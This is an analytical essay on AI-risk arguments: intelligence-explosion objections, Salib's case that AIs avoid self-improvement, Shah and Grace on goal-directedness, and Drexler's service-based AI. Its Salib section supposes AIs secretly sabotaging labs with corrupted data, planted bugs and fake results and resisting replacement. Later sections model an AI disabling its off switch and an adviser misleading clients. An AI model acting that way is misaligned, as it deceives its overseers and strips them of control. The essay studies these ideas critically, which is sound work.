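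Thorstad goes through every detailed reason Bostrom's book gives for expecting low recalcitrance. He accepts that better hardware, more reading, and refinements to a computer emulation of a human brain would improve an AI, but he sees no sign that such gains would continue for long. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and its benefits have been limited. He thinks Bostrom is restating the hope of an explosion, without giving evidence for it, when Bostrom suggests that a single insight may be all that is missing.

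Thorstad's best point is that history doesn't support Bostrom's fastest example. Bostrom assumes there that constant effort produces an 18-month doubling, which he says is roughly in line with Moore's law plus better software. But the effort behind Moore's law increased eighteenfold, and intelligence didn't keep pace with the hardware. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, whereas Bostrom's example requires it to fall. Bostrom presented the example only as an illustration, so this doesn't refute his whole case for speed, but it removes the one piece of historical data behind the example.

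### Benthall's predicting agent

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tries to work out the recalcitrance of prediction. He chooses this task because hacking a network or manipulating a person requires predicting how they will react. He argues that if an agent can't easily get better at prediction, it can't set off an intelligence explosion by itself.

His agent makes predictions with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

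P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

*P(H)* is the prior, the probability the agent gives a hypothesis *H* before it sees the data *D*, and *P(H|D)* is the probability it gives afterwards. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, and a barometer falls before 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. When the barometer falls, the chance of rain is 0.24/0.38, or about 63 per cent. A cleverer program can't improve on that answer without more data, such as a reading from another instrument.

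Benthall lists four things such an agent could try to improve:

| What the agent could improve | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect calculation leaves nothing to improve |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware sets a maximum |
| The prior | The agent has no intelligent way to choose a better one without data |
| The data | No known limit, but the agent has to get them from the outside world |

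He concludes that an agent can't gain enough by rewriting its own algorithms. It would mainly need faster hardware and better data. The model doesn't cover how hard those are to get, because that depends on the agent's surroundings. If they become harder to get as the agent improves, growth will slow.

But a limit on self-improvement can be far off. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms triple effective computing power each year, which would increase it more than two hundredfold in five years. An agent whose software had that much room for improvement could improve a great deal before Benthall's limits mattered. His model also describes a lone program that edits itself, whereas an AI laboratory buys chips, collects data and runs experiments. Under Ord's broader definition of recursive self-improvement, Benthall therefore leaves out much of the process.

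Benthall infers from slower growth that the future will probably contain many AI systems competing for resources, with none in control. He adds that regulators of hardware and data storage may matter more than the people who design algorithms. His point about regulators follows fairly well from his model, but his prediction of many competitors is less secure. Slow growth gives rivals time to catch up, but if one company or government owned most of the chips and data, its systems could still pull ahead. Many competing systems could also do harm even if none dominated.

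### Replies to Thorstad

Defenders of an explosion can accept that ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of research. Suppose each doubling of an AI's capability doubles the research it can do and makes the next doubling one and a half times as hard. The next doubling then takes three-quarters as long. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes nine and the third just under seven, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each doubling instead makes the next one three times as hard, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows.

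Thorstad's figure for chips is on the fast side of that line. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. The eighteenfold rise in human research effort over that period means each doubling was only about 14 per cent harder than the one before. A workforce that doubled with every doubling of the chips would have kept up easily. Harder ideas therefore can't rule out an explosion by themselves. Thorstad's objection also depends on his claim that ability lags behind computing power, so that twice the hardware gives much less than twice the research.

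*Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought co-wrote, treats doubling effective computing as roughly equivalent to doubling the number of AI researchers. In a discussion of the paper, a critic objected that language models need exponentially more computing for each linear gain in accuracy, and that identical copies lack the varied ideas and backgrounds of human researchers. Davidson's co-author answered that the copies would work on different problems in parallel rather than try to be more accurate on a single one. The co-author also imagined copying an engineer called Ava. Every copy would be as good as she is, while a company that kept hiring humans would have to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The critic replied that a company staffed only by copies of Ava would have all her blind spots.

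Working in parallel answers the point about accuracy but doesn't remove the blind spots. The critic agreed that a few duplicates of Ava would raise output roughly in proportion. An explosion requires that to hold through many doublings, but by then the copies would probably be repeating one another's ideas and waiting for the same equipment. The paper's evidence doesn't settle whether an explosion would happen. One of its estimates measures the returns to research in linear programming, a standard method of optimization. The feedback would speed up only if the returns were above 1, and the 90 per cent range, corrected after a reader found a misplaced decimal point, runs from 0.82 to 2.42.

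*Rebooting the singularity* also distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which it argues is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly judges the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could produce changes that matter for safety within a short time. Thorstad's objections have much less force against this weaker claim, because it requires only a few quick doublings. He has good reason to reject a thousandfold explosion as unproven, but he hasn't shown that progress will be slow enough for people to keep up.

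### Salib on the danger of a successor

Omohundro's list of sub-goals for advanced AI included both improving itself and protecting its goals from alteration. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that these two conflict. People have reason to fear building an AI more capable than themselves, because they can't guarantee that it will share their goals. An AI that built a more capable AI would have the same problem. When Salib writes of an AI's fears and reasons, he means only that a goal-directed system would act as if it had them.

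Salib imagines an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. It builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it, and the new AI dismantles its maker's hardware for the metal. Giving the new AI the same goal as its maker does not always prevent conflict. If the original AI's goal is to maximize the number of paper clips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that goal will try to maximize its own paper clips, and the two will compete for wire.

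The original could try to avoid this by training the successor with the same reward signal, or by retraining itself. Salib replies that an AI may not have learned the goal its reward was supposed to teach. In one experiment he describes, an AI learned to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest used up one key, and there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. The researchers then moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now worthless. Similarly, a paper-clip AI might come to value bending metal. A successor trained on the same reward might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead, which would make it a powerful rival to the original.

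An AI couldn't just copy its real goal into an improved version of itself, because a learned goal is spread over billions of numbers inside the model and nobody knows how to read it. Salib thinks learned goals will usually differ from the intended ones, because many goals earn the same reward during training and concrete goals are easier to plan around than abstract ones. He gives the example of people, who value food and sex for their own sake even though natural selection favoured those who left descendants. The chest experiment shows that such a mismatch can happen in a simple AI, but it is much weaker evidence that a highly capable AI couldn't detect or correct one.

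### The order in which abilities arrive

An AI that doesn't recognize the danger won't be deterred by it, and an AI that knows how to give a successor its own goals has nothing to fear. So for Salib everything depends on when an AI acquires three abilities, which are improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He works out what happens in each possible order:

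| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, recognition, alignment | Improves itself for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, recognition | Improves itself without a pause | High |
| Recognition, then the other two in either order | Waits until it can both improve itself and align a successor | Low |
| Alignment, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

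Salib expects AIs to become able to recognize the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve themselves, and then to align the improved systems. To improve itself deliberately, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might pursue them differently, which is nearly all it needs to recognize the risk. It also has to be good at AI research. Aligning a successor is harder still, because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build a capable one with the right goals. Humans show the same pattern, since most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib predicts that AI progress will plateau at about the human level, at least if AIs can influence it.

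The order is plausible, but an AI could recognize a risk without acting on it, just as some people understand the danger and keep building AI. Salib's evidence includes GPT-4, a language model from 2023 that could explain the argument when asked, but this doesn't show that the argument would guide its choices. An AI might also stumble into improvements by trial and error, without much understanding of itself. Salib calls this a fluke and thinks deliberate research would be more reliable. That is probably true, but automated trial and error can take little enough compute to repeat many times.

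He also responds to anyone who thinks one of the dangerous orders is more likely. If AIs learned to align successors before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than AI research. People can already do AI research, so they would presumably solve alignment soon too. This argument works only if alignment is about as hard for people as it is for AIs.

### Faster hardware and temporary copies

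Readers of an early version objected that many improvements don't change an AI's goals. An AI could run on faster chips or start more copies of itself, and neither requires new training.

Salib replies that improving hardware would take many visible steps in the real world, perhaps including building a chip factory, so people might notice and intervene. He adds that a mind running extremely fast might develop new priorities. Copies could compete if each one's goals referred only to itself, and large groups often act in ways that none of their members intended.

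These replies are fairly weak. An AI could rent computing power without building a factory, and it could delete each copy after an hour's work, before the copies had time to diverge. It also isn't obvious that goals will be self-referential. An AI trained to fix software might care whether the software works, regardless of who fixed it.

But if an AI can safely use only more hardware and more copies, it must give up the new training methods and designs that might improve it fastest, or first prove that they preserve its goals. If Benthall is right, hardware matters more, and Thorstad gives reasons to think hardware takes time to improve. An AI restricted this way could still become dangerous, but people would have a better chance of seeing it happen.

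### An AI that solves alignment only for itself

A misaligned AI that learned to align successors with its own goals would still be misaligned with humans, and it could then improve itself freely and pass on its bad goals. Salib accepts this. He claims only that there would be a pause before then, giving humans a realistic chance to solve alignment first and apply the solution to existing AIs.

How good that chance is depends on whether alignment is as hard for an AI as it is for us. Some readers suspected that it would be easier for an AI with a simple goal, since a goal like calculating the digits of pi is easier to pass on than everything people care about. Salib can reply that a trained AI's goals are unlikely to be simple and that the AI can't read them any more than we can. But an AI could experiment on copies of itself and put thousands of them to work on the problem at once. It might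 also make small changes to itself and keep a backup. The backup helps only if something other than the changed AI decides when to restore it, because an AI with new goals would have reason to protect them.

### Improvement by other hands

Humans don't need an AI's consent to improve it. Salib acknowledges that companies and governments are racing to build better AI despite the dangers, since each expects the others to continue if it stops. In a footnote he suggests that the race may be what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which everyone would prefer to hold back if everyone else does. A stag hunt is easier to resolve than a conflict in which each side gains by cheating, but resolving it still takes a lot of trust.

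Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do, because there would be only a few of them at first, they might be able to inspect one another's code, and exact copies could predict one another's choices. They might also corrupt data, plant bugs, damage hardware or mislead researchers with fake results, and so stop humans from building stronger AIs.

If preventing an explosion requires AIs to secretly sabotage laboratories, that is hardly reassuring, because such AIs are misaligned and are already deciding what humans may build. Salib also observes that developers will probably stop running an AI once they have a better one, which he counts as another reason for AIs to obstruct human research. It could equally be a reason for an AI to gamble on building a successor. Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of achieving its goal if it waits and a 30 per cent chance if it builds a successor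 that may or may not share the goal. It would do better to build the successor, even though the attempt would probably fail.

Salib's argument also assumes that the AI cares about the distant future. An AI whose goal ends with today's task has no stake in what its successor does next year, so it has no reason to refuse when an engineer asks for help training one. Salib calls narrow AI tools that people use to improve AI a serious danger, but he sets them aside because they don't fit the classic argument he is answering. Almost none of his objection therefore applies to recursive self-improvement driven by humans, which leaves only Thorstad's objection to answer.

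### What each objection removes

If Thorstad is right, Bostrom can't rely on a fast takeoff, which was his main reason to think that one project would get far enough ahead to take over the world. Thorstad's objection doesn't affect the claims that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal and that most goals would give it reason to seek resources. He approves of newer arguments that don't assume an intelligence explosion, but he thinks their proponents have more to prove. They must explain how an AI could take control when rivals and governments have time to react. They must also show that hacking, money and influence would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, when he thinks even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one. And if the danger is distant, they must explain why people should work on it now instead of leaving it to better-informed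 successors. Slow growth alone doesn't make the danger distant, though, since AI could reach the human level soon and improve only gradually after that.

If Salib is right, an AI with a long-term goal has no motive to improve itself until it can do so safely. It would still have the goal, and humans could still build a superintelligence without help from AI. Salib says his argument should lower estimates of existential risk but isn't a reason to regulate less. He wants regulators to pay more attention to cyberattacks, deception by AI systems, and people who use AI to make chemical or biological weapons.

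## Shah's question whether a capable AI must pursue a goal

Thorstad and Salib dispute how an AI would improve, but both allow that it might have a goal. Rohin Shah questioned whether it must have one. When he entered AI safety, he thought the task was to give an AI the right utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number for how good it is. He worked on ways to infer one from human behaviour. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) attributes this view to what he had read about AI risk. The people writing about it assumed, often without saying so, that any superintelligent AI would maximise some utility function over the long-term future. Shah found this assumption hard to question because he hadn't noticed it.

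He had also accepted it because it seemed to have mathematical support. People have long modelled rational agents as expected-utility maximisers, and there are arguments that others can exploit anyone who chooses differently. Shah calls these coherence arguments.

### The money pump

The simplest coherence argument is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and ten units.

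| Trade | What the agent holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 10 |
| Gives up A and one unit for C | C | 9 |
| Gives up C and one unit for B | B | 8 |
| Gives up B and one unit for A | A | 7 |

The agent has A again and is three units poorer, although it liked every trade. A dealer could repeat the cycle twice more and leave it with one unit. No set of numbers can describe its preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. An agent that ranks the three by consistent numbers never loses money this way.

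Other coherence arguments deal with gambles. They lead to the rule that a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) × U(o)

For each action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility *U* of every possible outcome *o* by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. An action with a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise nothing, scores 6, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed outcome worth 5.

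Shah used to hear people argue that a superintelligent AI would kill us all. They reasoned that it would notice and fix any habit that let others exploit it, so it would be rational and therefore maximise expected utility. Such an agent would protect itself and gather resources, which would lead it to kill us. If this argument were sound, nobody could build a highly intelligent AI that lacked goals.

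### Every behaviour maximises something

In 2018 Shah objected that we can describe anything at all as maximising expected utility. Take a robot that twitches its arm left or right at random. Three twitches can make eight different sequences, and suppose the robot happens to go left, left, right. Call that history *h\** and define

U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and 0 otherwise

The robot's sequence scored 1 and every other sequence would have scored 0, so the robot maximised *U*. If it had gone right three times, we could have given the 1 to that sequence instead. Because this works for any behaviour, learning that a machine maximises some utility function doesn't tell us what it will do next.

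The same trick works for the agent in the money pump. If we assign a utility of 1 to the history in which it makes those three trades and pays for them, it got exactly what it wanted. Grace (2021) gives an everyday example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Someone who flies to Paris and back ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't cheated them, because they wanted the trip. Coherence rules out going in circles only among things the agent cares about, and it doesn't determine what those are.

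Power-seeking doesn't follow either. An agent that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would have reason to guard its motors and electricity supply. The random robot has no such reason, because if it breaks down after the second twitch, we can assign a utility of 1 to the history in which that happens.

Shah also imagines a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything. The rules about gambles would not apply there, and almost the only rule left would be that an agent which chooses A over B and B over C must choose A over C. Nobody could infer human extinction from that rule, so anyone who thinks AI would still be dangerous in such a world must have another reason.

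A twitching robot could still be intelligent, because in principle a machine could understand the world very well without its understanding affecting its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is because of what engineers and their customers want, and it doesn't show that intelligence requires a goal.

Other readers thought Shah had refuted a claim that nobody made. They took Yudkowsky to mean only that an agent which already has goals should maximise expected utility. Shah answered that people, himself included, had come away believing the stronger claim, whether or not anyone had intended it.

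### Grace's force towards goals

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that he overlooked an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace tries to identify this connection. She points out that Shah's objection is about whether coherence logically implies goals, whereas people who worry about AI need only a probable link. Coherence might make some kinds of behaviour much more common without ruling any out.

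She also distinguishes what an agent does from what goes on inside it. Two couples are sitting in cars parked in their driveways. One couple are happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

In her AI example, a program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at first, and can't attend the morning classes. An observer couldn't prove the program was incoherent, since it might just like agreeing with salespeople. But suppose it contains mechanisms that favour saving money and getting a better membership, and weighs the two differently in each decision.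 Then it is wasting money by its own standards and has reason to change.

Grace describes three ways such a change could happen. The AI could correct itself, its developers could correct it or select a more consistent version, or more consistent AIs could do better in competition. She expects the corrected AI to resemble the original. If an AI will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start preferring some peculiar sequence of trades. Because the corrected AI wastes less, it gets more of what it was already pursuing, and so becomes more goal-directed.

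She doesn't know how strong this force is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still fail a test devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many would rather have a certain $1 million than a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they would also rather have a 10 per cent chance of $5 million than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires

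0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million)

and the second requires the opposite. Grace cautions against inferring too much from human failures, because computers have quickly managed things that took evolution a very long time. An AI that can edit itself might also find its inconsistencies much cheaper to repair than we do.

### Where Shah and Grace differ

Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target. If an agent already cares about fairly simple things, he said, the coherence argument goes through, but then someone has assumed goal-directedness at the start. Grace proposed separating an AI that weakly has goals, meaning that it has some drive towards something at least sometimes, from one that strongly has them and pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted this. They agreed that coherence might push an AI from weak goals to strong ones, and that it can't show that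 an intelligent machine must have weak goals to begin with. (Bensinger suggested that Shah replace "imply" with "entail" in his title, because people often use "imply" for something that is merely probable.)

Grace and Shah still differ, mostly over what follows from this result. Grace thinks the force makes goal-directed AI more likely, which is at least a weak reason to expect danger. Shah thinks his objection limits which arguments people can use, but shouldn't by itself change anyone's estimate of the risk very much. He is also less willing than Grace to assume weak goals. He could imagine a superintelligent expert system, a program that applies rules gathered from specialists, that didn't care about anything, and he doubted that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cared about anything either. Grace summarized the exchange in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior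 of advanced AI?*, which keeps Shah's point that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness, and Shah approved the summary.

GPT-3 is a poor guide to later models. Its developers trained it mainly to predict text, whereas companies have since trained language models by rewarding them for results, such as a program that passes its tests. Such training gives the newer models a more plausible source of goals, but it has little to do with coherence.

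The AI researcher Richard Ngo disputed Grace and Shah's shared assumption that we know what it means for a real machine to maximise expected utility. He compared utility to health points in a video game. A character dies when its points run out, and one could prove theorems about why it is good to have more. Real people also die when they suffer enough damage, but a doctor designing an artificial liver would learn nothing about livers by trying to maximise its health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, replied that a points system could still help greatly in deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said that people who design AI are more like the doctor designing the liver.

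Ngo's objection weakens Grace's argument more than Shah's. Grace's argument depends on an AI having internal preferences that can conflict, and nobody has a reliable way to identify them. She says in a footnote that it isn't clear to her when an internal mechanism counts as a preference. The force she describes may be real, but no one can yet measure it in a given AI.

### Pseudo-agents

A year later, Grace was more doubtful about where the force leads. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that "goal-directed" covers very different machines. A true utility maximiser would usually have reason to control almost everything, because of instrumental convergence. But no physical machine can do all the necessary calculation, so real machines with goals only approximate a utility maximiser. She calls these machines pseudo-agents and counts people among them.

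Pseudo-agents differ in how much they will do to bring about an outcome. An ordinary thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. A more elaborate one might also open and close the windows. Grace's extreme example is a system that rebuilds the house, pays for research and starts a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

Weak pseudo-agents, her term for systems near the thermostat's end, make an outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to achieve it or trying to become more consistent. Such a system could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules like "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It would work well in the kind of house its designers had in mind. Nothing would push it to become more coherent, because none of its rules leads it to examine itself.

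Even an AI that does examine itself may fail to improve. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers oranges to the level of pears. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so a dealer could take its money as easily as before by charging it for trades around this cycle. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successful repairs, but she doesn't know.

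In the world she describes, one AI tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible and another directs traffic. The Walmart AI plans strategy and forecasts sales, but it doesn't invent a technology for controlling customers' brains, because its designers didn't give it that sort of behaviour. Whether such an AI is possible depends on whether it can be inventive about business without becoming inventive about everything else. The house-tidying rules don't show that it can, since they aren't inventive. Running a company constantly brings up situations that nobody wrote a rule for, and a system that handles them well is goal-directed in the sense used here, even if it is far from a perfect maximiser.

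In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, Shah also said that trained systems didn't seem to choose actions by calculating which would earn the most reward. Instead, they followed many rules of thumb they had learned that tended to earn it. He expected general AI built with similar methods to be a jumble of such rules that together push its behavior in some direction, and he doubted that anyone could separate its goal from its intelligence, any more than they can in a person.

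When the interviewers asked why that would make AI safer, he said he didn't know that it would, only that it made him less confident in the original arguments. That seems right. Ambitious people also act on a mix of habits and impulses, and some of them have still conquered countries. An AI could be dangerous without being a perfect maximiser, so people who worry about AI lose little by giving up the claim that it will be one.

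### What people will want to build

Although Shah denies that intelligence requires goals, he thinks a superintelligent AI would quite likely have them by default, for economic reasons. People want machines that will achieve their goals. If a machine is much more capable than its owner, it makes sense for the owner to let it make most decisions. A goal-directed machine can also find methods that no person would have thought of. Shah's example is a surprising move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, played against a champion.

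These reasons support goal-directedness better than they support a long-term goal. Shah imagines an owner who gives an AI its instructions each morning. The AI plans only for that day and the owner looks after the longer aim, so together they can pursue a project for years without the AI having a long-term goal. Shah doesn't call this arrangement safe, since a very powerful AI could do a lot of harm in a day, though an AI that plans only a day ahead has less reason to wait for a better opportunity.

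Grace doubts that the market favours extreme goal-directedness. Employers often prefer staff who reliably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If a system's relentless pursuit of its goal causes expensive surprises, customers will pay for a less relentless one. She adds that customers may still choose more goal-directedness than is good for everyone, because some of the harm falls on other people.

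Suppose a more aggressive system earns a company an extra $1 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of doing $500 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $20 billion. The company can expect to gain $0.8 billion, but the expected result including the harm to others is a loss of $4 billion. The company would build the aggressive system even if it estimated the risk correctly.

### Alternatives to a fixed goal

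Shah expects AI to have goals by default, so he wants researchers to look for designs that are just as useful without them. One is an AI that carries out spoken requests with common sense. It would let its owner interrupt its task with a new one, because it would understand that nobody wants it to resist. Another is a corrigible AI, which helps people correct it. A third is Eric Drexler's proposal to divide the work among many limited AI services.

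One could describe each of these as maximising something, such as obedience to its owner. Shah resists this description because critics could then reply that a slight error in the goal would be disastrous. He hopes that people can build common sense or corrigibility into the way a system reasons, so that there is no separate goal to get slightly wrong. He says he doesn't know how to do this and claims only that nobody has shown it to be impossible.

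Between these designs and the classic maximiser is an AI whose goal is that a person gets what they want, when it isn't sure what that is. Researchers have studied this case in a model called the off-switch game. Suppose the AI has a plan and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its owner would value the plan at 10 and a 40 per cent chance that the owner would value it at −20:

| What the AI does | Expected value to the owner |
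|---|---|
| Goes ahead and disables the off switch | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Proposes the plan and leaves the switch working | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The AI does best by leaving the switch alone, because the owner will use it only if the plan is bad. An AI can therefore be goal-directed and still have no reason to resist shutdown, which is an exception to instrumental convergence. But this result requires the AI to be uncertain, the owner to judge the plan correctly, and the AI to interpret the owner's behaviour correctly. Shah thinks an AI would quite likely misread people and learn some other goal, which could be catastrophic.

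### Are the alternatives safer?

In the comments on Shah's post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked whether Shah was more optimistic about these alternatives or equally pessimistic about everything. Dai worried that readers might take false hope from Shah's focus on the faults of goal-directed AI. Dai was about as pessimistic about the alternatives as about goal-directed AI, because he thought goal-directed AI had advantages that would be hard to reproduce.

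One advantage of goal-directed agents was that a theory of them already existed, and people might some day use it to prove things about a particular agent's safety. There was no comparable theory of corrigibility, and perhaps there never could be. Shah would have liked one but didn't think there was time to develop it, and he expected an informal solution to be good enough. Dai answered that a theory also helps people think clearly when they aren't proving anything, and that he found corrigible agents very confusing. Shah strongly agreed and called this the biggest drawback of the alternatives.

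Dai also argued that goal-directed AI is economically efficient from the start. He added that alternatives to it must be both safe and efficient, and that competition might push them back towards having goals. Shah replied that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and he hoped to convince developers of that. He admitted that they might underestimate the danger or feel forced to race. Dai has the stronger argument here, because even well-informed developers could build such a system if others would suffer most of the damage.

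Shah and Dai disagreed longest about human weakness. Most alternatives to a goal-directed AI leave people in charge, and people can be manipulated or fail to cooperate, and their values can drift. Shah objected that an AI's goal would also have to come from people. Dai suggested taking it from idealised versions of people, based on what we would want after thinking much longer and better than we do. Shah asked why real people couldn't choose to follow that advice when it became available, and Dai said that something might corrupt them first. Shah accepted that a goal-directed AI might solve this problem and that it wasn't clear whether an AI without goals could.

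By the end, Shah and Dai agreed that the alternatives to goal-directed AI were less well understood, but not on whether they were safer. Shah said he was more hopeful mainly because he was optimistic about AI safety in general and because the problems of goal-directed AI were well documented. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, since a design that few people have studied will have few documented problems. Dai didn't show that the two approaches were equally dangerous either. Their exchange supports research into AI without goals, but it gives no reason to trust such a system yet.

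### What defenders still have to show

Intelligence does not by itself make an AI pursue goals. Anyone who argues that a highly capable AI would seek power has to show both that it would care about outcomes and what it would do if it did. Several of Bostrom's premises, including the one about the treacherous turn, depend on the AI caring about outcomes, and no theorem about rational choice can prove that it would. Whether it does depends on what people choose to build and what their training methods produce.

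Defenders have a better argument from training than from coherence. If developers score an AI on results, an AI that trades in circles will score badly, and so will one that just wants its life to follow some peculiar sequence of events. Training will tend to remove both. Shah now thinks reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it, is more likely than he once believed to produce general AI, so he expects more goal-directedness, though he still doesn't think it is certain.

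It is less clear whether training would produce a long-term goal. Developers usually train an AI in episodes and score each one separately. An AI that spent an episode earning money to use in later ones would get a lower score, so training should discourage this. But the AI might learn a goal that has no time limit and happens to earn high scores within each episode, much as the AI in Salib's example learned to collect keys it didn't need. People would have trouble telling that AI from one whose goal ended with the episode, because the two would behave alike throughout training.

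In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Shah guessed, very roughly, a 90 per cent chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry about the long-term future. He based this partly on his doubt about utility maximisers, but more on his expectation that AI would develop gradually and that researchers would fix its faults along the way.

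## General AI built from services, tools or predictors

Shah's point that goals do not follow from intelligence leaves open what a very capable AI without goals would look like. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general AI could consist of many separate services, with no single agent that does everything. Holden Karnofsky and Yoshua Bengio have proposed simpler designs, in which an AI gives answers and people act on them. If any of these designs can be as capable as a unified agent, then a self-improving AI with a long-term goal, the scenario that critics attack, is only one of several ways to reach general AI.

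### Bounded services

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. One of his main examples is translation. A translation system turns a text in one language into a text in another, and then the job is over. It may need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but it doesn't need power over anyone. Such a task is bounded, meaning that its scope, duration and resources are all limited.

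Drexler makes new use of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, arguing that if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one page. For such a limited goal, gathering extra resources wastes effort, and developers who reward speed and low cost will train that behaviour away. Well-optimised components, he writes, will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". That is plausible for behaviour that slows the system or raises its cost during training, but behaviour that does neither could survive, as the key-collecting did in Salib's example.

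Drexler defines general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities. A collection of AI services is therefore general if it includes the service of making new ones, even if no single service, such as a translator, is general by itself. When a client wants something that no existing service can do, the development services clarify the request, propose designs, train a new system, test it and monitor it in use. Drexler calls the whole collection comprehensive AI services.

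This arrangement separates learning from acting, which people can't easily do. A thousand self-driving cars can send their experience to the manufacturer, which trains one improved version, tests it and installs it in every car. The fleet gathers experience a thousand times as fast as a single car would, and no car rewrites its own software.

### Building a factory

Drexler outlines how services could share the work of engineering design. The same division of labour would work for a factory that makes heat pumps:

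| Service | What it receives | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The owner's request for 200,000 heat pumps a year | A list of aims, limits and open questions |
| Specification | The owner's answers | Measurable requirements for output, cost, noise and safety |
| Design | The requirements | Hundreds of possible layouts |
| Simulation | One layout at a time | Estimates of its output, cost and likely breakdowns |
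| Criticism | The three best layouts | Their faults, including any that the requirements overlooked |
| Purchasing | The layout that the owner picks | Orders and a timetable |
| Construction | One day of the timetable | Instructions for crews and machines, and a report in the evening |

The design and simulation services pass layouts back and forth until the results stop improving. The factory may take two years to build, but none of the services needs a goal that lasts that long, because the owner supplies it.

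If the chosen layout requires robots that can weld a new alloy and no existing service can control them, a development service collects welding data and trains a controller. Another service tests the controller for ways it could fail. Once the controller passes, it becomes one of the available services, and the owner of the next factory can use it.

AI research also consists of separate tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing tests and designing chips. Drexler reasons that if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate the parts of AI research that people still do. Suppose one service discovers a training method that halves the cost of training. With the same budget, the development services can then train better versions of every service, including the one that looks for training methods. This is recursive self-improvement, although no program alters itself.

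Drexler thinks this is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. A self-improving agent would need the same research abilities, and its makers would also have to combine them in one machine. He therefore accepts much of what Good expected but rejects the idea that a single machine would bring it about.

He also thinks that research could run very fast without people in the loop, because a better algorithm has no effect on the outside world until someone puts it into a product. People could still set the objectives and monitor the results without slowing the work down. But keeping the research from affecting the outside world depends on the barrier around the research systems, since a program that runs experiments needs real computers.

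### Keeping the services honest

An AI adviser could manipulate its client, whether or not it is part of a larger agent. Suppose developers reward an adviser for the results of its advice. Plan A would be worth 10, but the client will accept it only half the time if the adviser describes it honestly. Plan B would be worth 7, and the client will accept it 90 per cent of the time if the adviser uses a misleading sales pitch. The adviser's expected reward is therefore higher for misleading the client about plan B (6.3) than for describing plan A honestly (5).

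| How developers score the adviser | Plan A, described honestly | Plan B, with the sales pitch |
|---|---|---|
| By the expected result | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 |
| By the result if the client follows the advice | 10 | 7 |

Drexler recommends the second way of scoring, because being more persuasive then doesn't raise the adviser's score. He admits that competition could still favor persuasive advisers if companies sell whichever adviser attracts the most customers.

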